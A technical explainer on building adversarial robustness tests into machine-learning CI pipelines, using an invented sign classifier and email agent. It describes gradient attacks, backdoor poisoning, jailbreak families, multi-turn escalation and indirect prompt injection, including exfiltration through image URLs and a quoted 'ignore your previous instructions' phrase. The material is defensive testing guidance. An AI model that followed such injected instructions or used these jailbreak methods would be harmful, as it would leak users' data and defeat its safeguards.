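# Adversarial robustness testing in machine-learning CI pipelines and the reporting of residual risk

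## What adversarial tests add to a CI pipeline

Adversarial robustness testing means deliberately attacking a machine-learning model, under stated rules, to measure how often the attacks succeed. Continuous integration (CI) is an older software engineering practice in which a system is automatically rebuilt and tested whenever someone changes it. A team that combines the two keeps a set of attacks and runs it against every new version of its model, hoping to find new weaknesses before that version reaches users.

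People have attacked machine-learning systems for about as long as they have relied on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of the field, starts with spam filters in the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that slight changes to a message could get it past a filter. Image classifiers became the main subject after 2014. Large language models (LLMs) have since made possible attacks that anyone can write in plain English.

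### Builds, tests and gates

A *CI pipeline* is the automated sequence of builds and tests that runs whenever code, data, a model or a prompt changes. Continuous integration has settled rules in ordinary software. The guide *Continuous Integration* (2024), first published in 2001, describes a practice in which every developer merges new work into a shared mainline of the code at least once a day, and an automated build with tests checks each merge. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the usual pipeline stages as build, test, package and deploy. If a programmer changes the function that adds tax to an invoice, the pipeline builds the program, runs the stored tests and reports whether they passed.

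A *gate* is a test whose failure stops a merge or a release. If a test of an invoice total fails, for example, the new code stays out of the mainline until somebody fixes it. *Continuous Integration* describes a strict form of this, the gated commit, in which new code waits on a separate branch and moves to the mainline only after a green build. In the guide's words, "99.9% green is still red," so a single failing test blocks the merge.

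Strictness in CI works because ordinary tests mostly give the same result each time, so a failure means that somebody broke something. IEEE's *Continuous integration* lists three requirements: a single authoritative mainline, a build that runs without manual steps, and a test suite that people trust enough to act on. If any of these is missing, the tooling produces reports that nobody uses. For a trained model, trust in the tests is the hardest requirement to meet.

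### What changes when the thing under test is a trained model

A model's results are statistical. Nobody expects an image classifier to get every photograph right, so the team has to choose a pass mark instead of requiring every test to pass. LLMs add variation of their own, including in agents, which are programs in which an LLM carries out tasks with tools such as e-mail. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, points out that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. A test can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next even if nothing has been changed.

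Behaviour can also change while the program code stays the same. Someone might rewrite a sentence in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, or retrain the model on newer data. A change in how the data is prepared can also introduce errors. *RiskBlend* (2026), a study of which test inputs to run first when a model changes, includes a scenario in which the old and new versions get the same training samples and features and only the method of normalising the numbers differs, so any new errors must come from the normalisation. A pipeline that starts only when program code changes would miss some of these cases.

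In *CTML*, Ahmed (2026) proposes continuous tests in four areas: data quality, data drift, model quality and the pipeline itself. In a trial on a predictive maintenance system, the tests detected drift, falling performance and bottlenecks that traditional tests might overlook. Judging by their names, the four areas cover failures that happen without an attacker.

*Continuous Integration* describes a sound test suite as one in which some test fails whatever a mischievous imp breaks in the product's code, provided the imp can't change the tests. Someone attacking a deployed model typically leaves the code alone and looks for an input on which the model fails. Ordinary software has hostile users too, but a programmer can often find and fix the faulty line they exploit. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), attributes them to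 the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and a weakness of that kind can seldom be traced to one line.

High average accuracy is poor evidence that a model is safe under attack. A test set drawn from everyday use contains each kind of input about as often as it occurs there, so rare inputs have little effect on the average. But an attacker who finds one rare input that makes the model fail can send it repeatedly.

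### Two invented systems

Two systems serve as running examples. Both are invented, and so is every figure attached to them.

System A is a traffic-sign classifier that names the sign in a camera image. Its developers retrain it as new photographs come in. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) cites a real example of the danger from 2018 work by Eykholt and colleagues, in which a specially designed sticker on a stop sign caused a recognition model to mistake it for a speed-limit sign.

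System B is an LLM-based e-mail assistant that reads incoming messages and can send replies from the user's account. Anyone who knows the user's address can therefore send text to the model. CAISI's tests of a comparable agent included attacks meant to make it send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger, or a personalised phishing e-mail to everyone the user was meeting that day.

### The vocabulary, applied to Systems A and B

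A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. One for System A might describe a vandal who wants drivers' cars to misread stop signs, has no access to the model's internals, can put stickers on the sign but can't reach the camera, and will spend an afternoon on the attack. One for System B might describe a stranger who wants the user's private mail, knows which assistant the user has, and can send a hundred messages before anyone notices. Tekeste and colleagues note that the attacker's knowledge can range from full access to a model's parameters (white-box) to a limited number of queries (black-box).

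An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, such as the stop sign with its sticker. The *perturbation size*, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input in a test, under a stated measure of distance. For System A, the rule might be that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which most people would hardly notice. A sticker breaks that rule because it changes a few pixels by much more, so a sticker test needs another measure, perhaps the share of the sign covered. Epsilon has little meaning for System B because the attacker writes the whole message.

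The *attack budget* is the number of attempts, queries or optimisation steps a test allows the attacker, such as 100 steps of adjustment per photograph or 25 messages per scenario. A result is hard to interpret without its budget, because a model that resists ten attempts may fail on the eleventh.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. If System A names the sign correctly in 960 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 96%. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under every attack tried within the stated limits. Suppose the team runs one attack that adjusts pixels and another that adds stickers. A photograph counts as a failure if System A misnames the sign under either attack. If System A still names the sign correctly under both attacks in 610 of the 1,000 photographs, its robust accuracy is 61%.

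The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and whoever reports it must state whether it counts attempts, inputs or scenarios. Say the team writes 50 scenarios for System B and makes 10 attempts at each, and 40 of the 500 attempts succeed, spread over 15 scenarios. The ASR per attempt is 8%. *ASR at k*, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 30% for k = 10. Similarly, when CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for single attempts to 80% for 25 attempts.

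People often confuse two kinds of attack on LLMs. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give help that its rules forbid, as when System B's own user asks for a convincing fake bank letter and presents it as a chapter of a novel. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *indirect* when the text is hidden in content the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail. For example, a stranger's message to System B might contain an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Here the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and may never see the text. As CAISI explains, the weakness is structural because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into a single input.

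*Safeguards* are protections around the model, such as input filters, output classifiers and confirmation steps. For example, System B might ask the user before it writes to an address for the first time. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system, so in their view a system can behave safely even if its model remains vulnerable. A test report for System B should therefore make clear whether the safeguards were on.

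In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence it faces. If System B's filter blocks messages containing "ignore your previous instructions", an adaptive attacker can give the same instruction in polite Portuguese. The *judge* is the program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. For System A, a program can compare the model's label with the true one. For System B, a script can check the outbox for a message to the attacker's address, but if the harm is in the wording of a reply, the team may need a second model or a human reader.

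### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

Teams use "adversarial testing" to mean both regression testing and discovery. Regression testing checks whether a change has reintroduced a vulnerability the team already knew about, while discovery searches for vulnerabilities nobody has found yet.

Regression testing carries over from software with little change. *Continuous Integration* recommends that when a slower, later test catches a bug, the team should if possible add a quick test for it to the first build, so that the bug stays fixed. For a model, the equivalent is the *regression suite*, a stored set of attacks, including ones that once worked, which the pipeline replays on every new version. If a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation took over System B in March, the team adds that invitation to the suite, and the pipeline tests April's version against it. A regression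 suite works well as a gate because the attacks stay the same from run to run, so the team can compare versions and predict how much time and compute each run will need.

However, the suite measures resistance only to the attacks in it, as an experiment by CAISI shows. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that places an agent in simulated settings such as an office or a bank, to test an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model had done well against AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random part of the office tasks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

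A team that replayed only the old attacks would have seen the score improve from the previous Claude version to this one. The improvement was real but was little guide to how the model would fare against a determined attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date and neither percentage describes a current model, but newer models still resist known attacks better than new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so measuring it still helps a buyer choose. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse, which suggests building a regression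 suite from attacks that have beaten strong models.

Discovery has no natural end, and its result depends on who is searching. OpenAI reported a comparison between GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, and human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. These are a company's own figures for its own tool, but a developer who saw only the human result would have thought the same model much more secure.

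Each job informs the others. After OpenAI's automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, the company retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it. ITPro quotes the company as saying that this training prioritises attacks that its agents currently fail to resist. Once a model has trained on an attack, passing a regression test for that attack may show only that the model has learned to recognise it, so the team also needs to test variants that it kept out of training.

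Test suites also become outdated. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) notes that new attack methods appear regularly and that attackers frequently bypass existing defences, which leaves maintainers of testing tools with recurring work for as long as the tools are in use. A team's private collection of attacks needs the same ongoing maintenance.

### Noise, drift and attack

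"Robustness" has two meanings, which causes trouble in pipelines. Engineers call a model robust when it copes with changes in its working conditions. For System A, these include rain, mud and low sun, which make signs harder to read, and a move to a country with different signs. Engineers are right to test for these changes, but none of them is intended to fool the model. According to Tekeste and colleagues, work on natural shifts in the data assumes no adversary, while adversarial work deals with worst-case or malicious changes, and "robustness" by itself in the adversarial field means resistance to worst-case or malicious changes.

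A noise test applies random disturbances and measures their average effect, whereas an adversarial test searches for the disturbance that does the most damage. Random noise of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel may hardly affect System A, but an attacker who chooses the change to each pixel, within the same limit, may be able to make the system misread most signs.

A drift monitor will not reliably catch an attack, because it compares incoming data as a whole with the training data, and one poisoned e-mail among ten thousand legitimate ones barely changes the statistics. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy, non-regression, robustness, fairness and privacy among the properties to monitor in a deployed model. If a dashboard shows a single figure for robustness, the label should specify which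 kind of robustness was measured.

### The order of the work

The team starts by defining a threat model, which it needs to tell which attacks matter. It then picks the attacks and decides where in the pipeline each should run, since some take seconds and others days. It records robust accuracy or attack success rate alongside clean accuracy, so that it notices if making the model more robust also makes it worse in ordinary use. The team should set the pass mark before it sees the results. The report then states what the team tested and within which limits.

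The last item to record is *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place. For System B, the entry might say that a hidden instruction still occasionally gets the assistant to reply to a stranger, and that the confirmation step catches most of these replies. Such entries are likely to be permanent in some form, since OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues set no general level of tolerable risk because it depends on the application, so someone responsible for System B has to decide what is tolerable and sign the entry.

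## Choosing which attacks to run

The choice of attacks depends mainly on what the attacker in the threat model can reach. The vandal who threatens System A can put stickers on a sign but can't touch the training photographs, so that threat model calls for a sticker attack but not a search for corrupted training data. But System A's developers keep adding photographs, and someone who supplies those photographs could corrupt them. Most teams will therefore need several threat models, and a list of known attacks to compare them with.

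The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a good starting list of attacks. They separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as LLMs. Within each group they sort attacks by the stage at which the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or get restricted information (privacy). For generative systems they add misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

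The choice of attacks depends mostly on the attacker's capabilities. An attacker of a predictive system might control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the trained model, or might only be able to query it. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues also list *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. Anyone who knows the user's address has some resource control over System B. The team can drop any attack that needs a capability no plausible attacker has.

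Each attack in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. A team can label its tests with these identifiers so that outsiders know which attack each test covers. Since June 2025, NIST's website has carried a notice of an error on the page where the taxonomy's index of attacks begins, so it is worth checking each identifier against the chapter that describes the attack.

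### Where each kind of attack can be tested

An *evasion* attack presents a trained model with an adversarial example. The team can test for evasion as soon as training ends, when it can inspect every parameter. It can then repeat the test on the deployed system, where it sees only what an outsider would see.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker plants or alters training data, sometimes to make the whole model useless. Vassilev and colleagues say that kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs. A *backdoor* makes the model misread any input that carries a particular mark, called the trigger. In an early example from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images, and the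 classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch. A poisoned System A could still score 96% on ordinary photographs while reading every stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign.

Clean accuracy won't reveal such a backdoor, so the team needs other checks. At data intake, the pipeline can compare each downloaded file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the publisher issued. This guards against an attacker who buys a web domain that a dataset links to and replaces the images there. The pipeline can also flag images that look unlike the rest, though this works better when an attacker has planted many than when they have planted a few.

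During training, the team can stage its own poisoning by adding some photographs with a trigger to a copy of the data and training a model on that copy. It then checks whether the filters removed the photographs and, if they didn't, whether the trigger works. Once the model is built, *trigger reconstruction* searches for a pattern that reliably makes it misclassify. This method generally assumes that the trigger always looks the same and appears in the same place, but Vassilev and colleagues describe newer triggers that move or change with the image.

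In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a deployed model and uses the answers to learn its design or build a working imitation. Attackers often build an imitation so they can run white-box attacks on it and then try the results on the original. To test for extraction, a team can train an imitation on the deployed model's answers, under the usual query limits, and measure how often the two models agree.

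In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Success can itself breach privacy, for example if the data came from patients with a rare disease. The simplest version uses the model's *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below the average for those records. Other versions need more computation because they train extra models to learn how losses differ between records inside and outside a training set. The team can run these attacks on the built model and count the false alarms, where a record is wrongly identified as training data, because it knows which records it used.

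A team can test a generative model for misuse through prompts by trying jailbreaks on the bare model and again on the deployed system with its safeguards on. The team needs both results to know how much of the protection comes from the safeguards.

### FGSM and PGD

System A's input is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can calculate a harmful change instead of guessing one. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the model's parameters so that the loss falls, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels so that the loss rises.

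The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. If ε is 8 brightness steps, a pixel at 120 goes to 128 if brightening it raises the loss, and to 112 if darkening it does.

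FGSM is quick but crude. The gradient is accurate only near the starting image, so it may no longer point in a good direction after thousands of pixels have each moved 8 steps at once.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value. The attack runs as follows:

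1. Start from a random image within ε of the original.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project each pixel back to within ε of its original value, and to within the 0 to 255 range of possible brightness.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack budget runs out, keeping the most damaging image found along the way.
5. Restart from other random images if the budget allows, and count the photograph as a failure if any run fools the model.

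The pixel that began at 120 may range from 112 to 128, and each step changes it by 2. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, so projection returns it to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, and this pixel's gradient may have turned negative, in which case the next step takes it down to 126. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. Restarts help because a run can get stuck at an image from which no small step increases the model's loss.

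Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) as written here increases the loss. It performs descent in a *targeted* attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit, and lowers the loss for that label.

The rule that no pixel may change by more than 8 steps uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel. Other attacks limit the number of pixels changed (ℓ0), the sum of the changes (ℓ1) or the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ2). A model may be robust under one of these limits and vulnerable under another, so the threat model has to include the limit that applies.

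### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

Two of the four are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops making progress. APGD-DLR avoids this by using the difference of logits ratio, which is the correct label's raw score minus the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the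 correct label scores 12 and the next two scores are 9 and 2, the ratio is 3 divided by 10, or 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the model look far more confident, but the ratio would still be 0.3.

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest input change that alters the model's prediction, whereas APGD maximizes the loss within a given ε.

Square, the fourth attack in the set, uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model for its scores, keeps the change if the correct label's score has fallen relative to the others, and repeats. Croce and Hein's other three attacks all depend on gradients, so a defence that scrambles the gradients could defeat all three while leaving the model as easy to fool as before. Square might still find the weakness. It also resembles an attack by an outsider who can only query the model. If a system returns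 labels without scores, the team needs a *decision-based* attack, which uses only the model's final answer. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for using a varied set of attacks. On some classifiers, one attack fails badly while another works well. Also, two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. If each attack fools System A on 30 of 100 photographs, and 10 of those photographs are the same, the two together fool it on 50. Reporting robust accuracy for each attack separately would give 70% both times, although System A's robust accuracy against the pair is 50%.

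AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard lists AutoAttack's result for each model beside the best known one, so stronger attacks can still lower the score. The paper also proposes choosing the combination of attacks automatically instead of by hand. AutoAttack is a sensible starting point for System A's pixel test, but it is a fixed package and can't adapt to a new defence.

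### Which version of an attack

Choosing APGD still leaves a choice of implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. It used nine image classifiers, some with defences. Five classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and four classified images from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which produce an answer, and backward passes, which produce a gradient. Without such a cap, an attack can look better merely because it uses more computation.

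The ranking rests on a score called *optimality*. For each attack, the researchers plotted robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner, leaving less area underneath. They also drew a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. The score is then

optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

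where A is the area under the attack's curve and A* the area under the reference curve. B is the area of a box as high as the clean accuracy and as wide as the ε at which the reference curve reaches zero. If B is 9, A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the score is 4.5 divided by 6, or 75%. The final ranking averages the scores over several models, so that an attack can't win by suiting only one. A score of 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best result found so far, since nobody knows the true smallest change.

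On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn scored highest, at 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%, which is a good reason not to gate a release on FGSM alone. No attack in the study reached 100%, so Cinà and colleagues also recommend combining attacks.

The differences between versions of the same attack were just as large. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 limit, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART's version made five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the passes before the attack had tried smaller changes. But on ImageNet with the per-pixel limit, the original code scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The researchers noticed that these two versions used different losses. Many libraries also return the last image an attack produced, even if an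 earlier one was better.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an attack implementation before using it to judge a model. One simple check from the benchmark is to remove the limit on ε. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always be able to fool the model, so a success rate below 100% suggests a fault in the attack or its settings. One library's version of the BB attack succeeded only 42.9% of the time. Maintainers may have fixed some of these faults since 2024, and others may have appeared, so a pipeline should record the exact library version and repeat the check after every upgrade. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so it does not rank Square or attacks on text.

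### Stickers and cruder tricks

The pixel test doesn't show whether a vandal's sticker will work when seen from a moving car. The car's camera sees the sign from different distances and angles, and in different light. Attack designers allow for this with *expectation over transformation*. At each step, they turn, shrink and dim the image in many random ways and choose the change to the pattern that works best on average. The resulting pattern is more likely to work outdoors. The team can run most of this in simulation, but it should also print a few stickers and photograph them on a real sign, since the simulation may leave out something that matters.

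This test gives the attack full access to System A, but the vandal has no such access. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a check against the worst case. The assumption of full access is more realistic than it seems, because an attacker can train a substitute model, design the sticker to fool it and hope that the sticker also fools System A. Still, the result will probably overstate what one person can do in an afternoon, and the report should mention this.

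Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Phishing pages imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without optimisation. System A's suite should therefore include a few attacks that anyone could carry out, such as covering part of the sign with tape.

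### Attacks on language models

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can only replace a word, not move it slightly towards another. Some attacks still use gradients to estimate which replacements are worth trying, and search for a string of text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. These attacks need access to the model's parameters, but a string found on a model with public parameters sometimes works on a closed one too. A team that rents its model through an API will rely mostly on methods that need only queries.

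The simplest option is a fixed collection of prompts. Vassilev and colleagues list several public ones, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks, as well as the open-source testing tools Garak and PyRIT. They also divide manual jailbreaks into two families, which is useful for checking coverage, since even a large collection is poor if it includes only one of them. Prompts in the first family make following instructions conflict with staying safe, for example by assigning the model a character who never refuses. Prompts in the second put a request into a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training probably didn't cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

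Like any regression suite, a fixed collection of attacks goes out of date. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so their scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

A stronger method uses an *attacker model*, an LLM that writes the attacks. It receives a goal and sends a first attempt to the target. A judge scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the reply and the score to write a new attempt. The loop ends when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The judge's quality matters a great deal because the attacker model in effect searches for replies that the judge scores highly. If the judge accepts any reply that begins politely, the loop will collect polite replies that contain nothing harmful.

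Some attacks require a conversation. In Crescendo, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker starts with harmless-looking questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden request, adapting to each answer. Its inventors first wrote the turns by hand, then had another LLM write them. A test of this kind needs limits on both the number of conversations and the number of turns. The judge also has to read the whole exchange, since several replies that look harmless may together provide the forbidden content.

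An attacker model that rewrites its attacks starts each new scenario without what it learned in the last one, unless someone stores those lessons. Developers can make the lessons last through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for successful attacks and adjusts its parameters so that it produces more like them. By December 2025, OpenAI had trained an attacker this way against a browser agent.

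Its successor, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacked. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and rewarded a varied group of defender models for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Finishing the task matters because an assistant that ignored all its mail would resist every injection but be useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each training scenario had a threat model that defined what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success, much like the one a CI team has to write.

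GPT-Red can also practice on a simulated target before attacking the live one. OpenAI gave it a description and a simulated copy of a vending machine system run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After refining its attacks on the copy, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live machine, including cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other teams have to build or buy their own attacker.

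Automated attackers often reuse known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work, as OpenAI has pointed out, so teams that use them should watch for repetition. Prompt injection is also hard to grade, because attackers' goals vary too much for a single grader to recognise them all. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses both problems. An LLM invents many attacker goals and writes separate grading rules for each, and the attacker model earns extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. The researchers report that the attacks were considerably more varied and only marginally less effective. A smaller team can use separate grading rules without training a model.

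### Testing every channel an agent reads

To test System B for indirect prompt injection, the team lists every source the assistant reads and asks who else can write to it. These sources might include message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations, linked web pages, older mail it searches, and tool output.

Anyone can put text in a message body, so most tests start there. They should include text the user can't see, and encoded text with a request to decode it. Attachments and invitations need their own tests because their text reaches the model by a different route. A filter on message bodies may not check a comment inside a document or the notes field of an invitation.

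A linked page gives the attacker more freedom, since they can change it after the e-mail has passed every filter. Vassilev and colleagues also describe multi-stage injections, in which the first text only sends the model to another resource that contains the real instructions. A test that scans the e-mail without opening the link would miss these.

Testers can easily overlook older mail. A hostile message may sit unread for weeks until the assistant finds it while searching for something else. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document in a searchable collection was enough to steer an LLM's answers. For System B, the test would plant a hostile message, add a few hundred ordinary ones after it, and then ask a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the planted message.

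Tool output deserves the same suspicion, because even a trusted tool can return text that a stranger wrote. For example, a team's own parcel-tracking tool might pass on a note from the parcel's sender.

The team then combines each channel with several attacker goals. The goals in sample conversations that OpenAI published with GPT-Red include forwarding an API key (a password used by programs), giving fraudulent payment instructions and turning off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026). Many such goals suit automated tests because a script can check the outcome, such as whether the planted key reached the attacker's address or whether two-factor authentication is still on.

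The script has to watch web requests as well as the outbox, because an injected instruction can make an assistant display an image from the attacker's website with private data written into the image's address. The data leaves as soon as the mail program requests the image. The taxonomy also includes an e-mail that makes the assistant send similar e-mails to everyone in the user's contacts. The team can test this safely with an invented address book. An attack that aims to produce a false summary of a message is harder to catch because it changes no settings and sends nothing out of the account, so the test needs a judge that compares the summary with the original.

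### The attacks chosen for Systems A and B

In System B, the stranger can send a hundred messages before anyone notices, but that limit doesn't apply to practice. The stranger knows which assistant the user has and could open an account with the same one to practise on, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. The table therefore sets separate limits for practice and live messages. As before, all the figures are invented.

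| System | Attacker | Access | Attack | Limits | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vandal | Can put stickers on signs; the test also grants full access to the model as a worst case | Sticker pattern optimised over many angles, distances and lighting conditions; tape and other crude tricks | At most 10% of the sign covered; 1,000 steps per pattern | The model misnames the stop sign in at least half of the simulated views |
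| A | Expert with a copy of the model | Can read all parameters and alter the camera image | AutoAttack | No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps | The model misnames a sign that it had named correctly |
| A | Supplier of photographs | Can add training photographs and labels | Backdoor planted in a copy of the training data | 50 photographs in every 10,000 | The retrained model reads a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit |
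| B | Stranger | Can write to any channel the assistant reads and has an account with the same assistant | Stored injections, then an attacker model that rewrites after each failure | 500 rehearsals, then 25 live messages per scenario | A planted secret leaves the account, a security setting changes, or the assistant writes to somebody it shouldn't |
| B | The user | Can type requests to the assistant | Fixed jailbreak collection, then multi-turn escalation | 10 conversations of up to 8 turns per forbidden request | The judge finds that the replies add up to usable help, such as a convincing fake bank letter |

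The team left out model extraction for System A because the AutoAttack test already assumes the attacker has the model. If the company regarded the model as a trade secret, extraction would need its own test. The team also left out membership inference because the training photographs show public road signs, and learning that a particular sign was among them would harm nobody. That would change if the photographs also recorded where individual drivers had been.

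System B's developers rent their LLM, so they can't inspect its training data or simulate a poisoning attack. They have to ask the supplier what it tested for. If they later trained the model further on customers' mail, they would have to add poisoning and membership inference to their tests. They don't test for theft of the system prompt, because the prompt contains nothing secret. They also leave out messages that keep the assistant busy with endless tasks, because a cap on running time stops those tasks and an ordinary software test can check the cap.

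## Placing the tests in the pipeline

Some of these attacks take thousands of times longer to run than others. Replaying one stored photograph against System A takes a few milliseconds, while testing for a planted backdoor means training a new model. A developer who has changed one sentence of System B's prompt wants results the same morning, and if the tests take all night, she will look for a way around them. Teams can split the tests into tiers, running the quick ones on every change and the slow ones less often.

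### Four tiers

The table shows one possible arrangement for Systems A and B. All the figures are invented.

| Tier | Trigger | System A | System B | If a test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change, about 10 minutes | Any proposed change to code, weights, prompt, tools or safeguards | Stored photographs; PGD with 20 steps and 5 restarts on 1,000 images | 200 stored attacks, 3 attempts each | Blocks the merge |
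| Nightly, a few hours | The clock, if anybody has merged a change since the last run | Square with 5,000 queries an image; 20 sticker patterns, 1,000 steps each | Attacker model, 25 messages in each of 50 scenarios | Alerts a named person |
| Release candidate, a day or two | A version that the team wants to release | AutoAttack on 10,000 images; printed stickers; planted backdoor | 500 rehearsals and 25 live messages per scenario; jailbreak conversations; human testers | Blocks the release |
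| Deployed system, weekly | The calendar, a supplier's notice, an odd result in a daily check, or a newly published attack | Stored photographs sent through the live service | Stored attacks sent to test accounts | Alerts whoever is on call |

The first tier can block a merge because it mostly repeats tests that the previous version passed. If the new version fails one, the proposed change is the obvious suspect. (How many failures should count, when System B's answers vary from run to run, depends on the sample size and the pass mark.)

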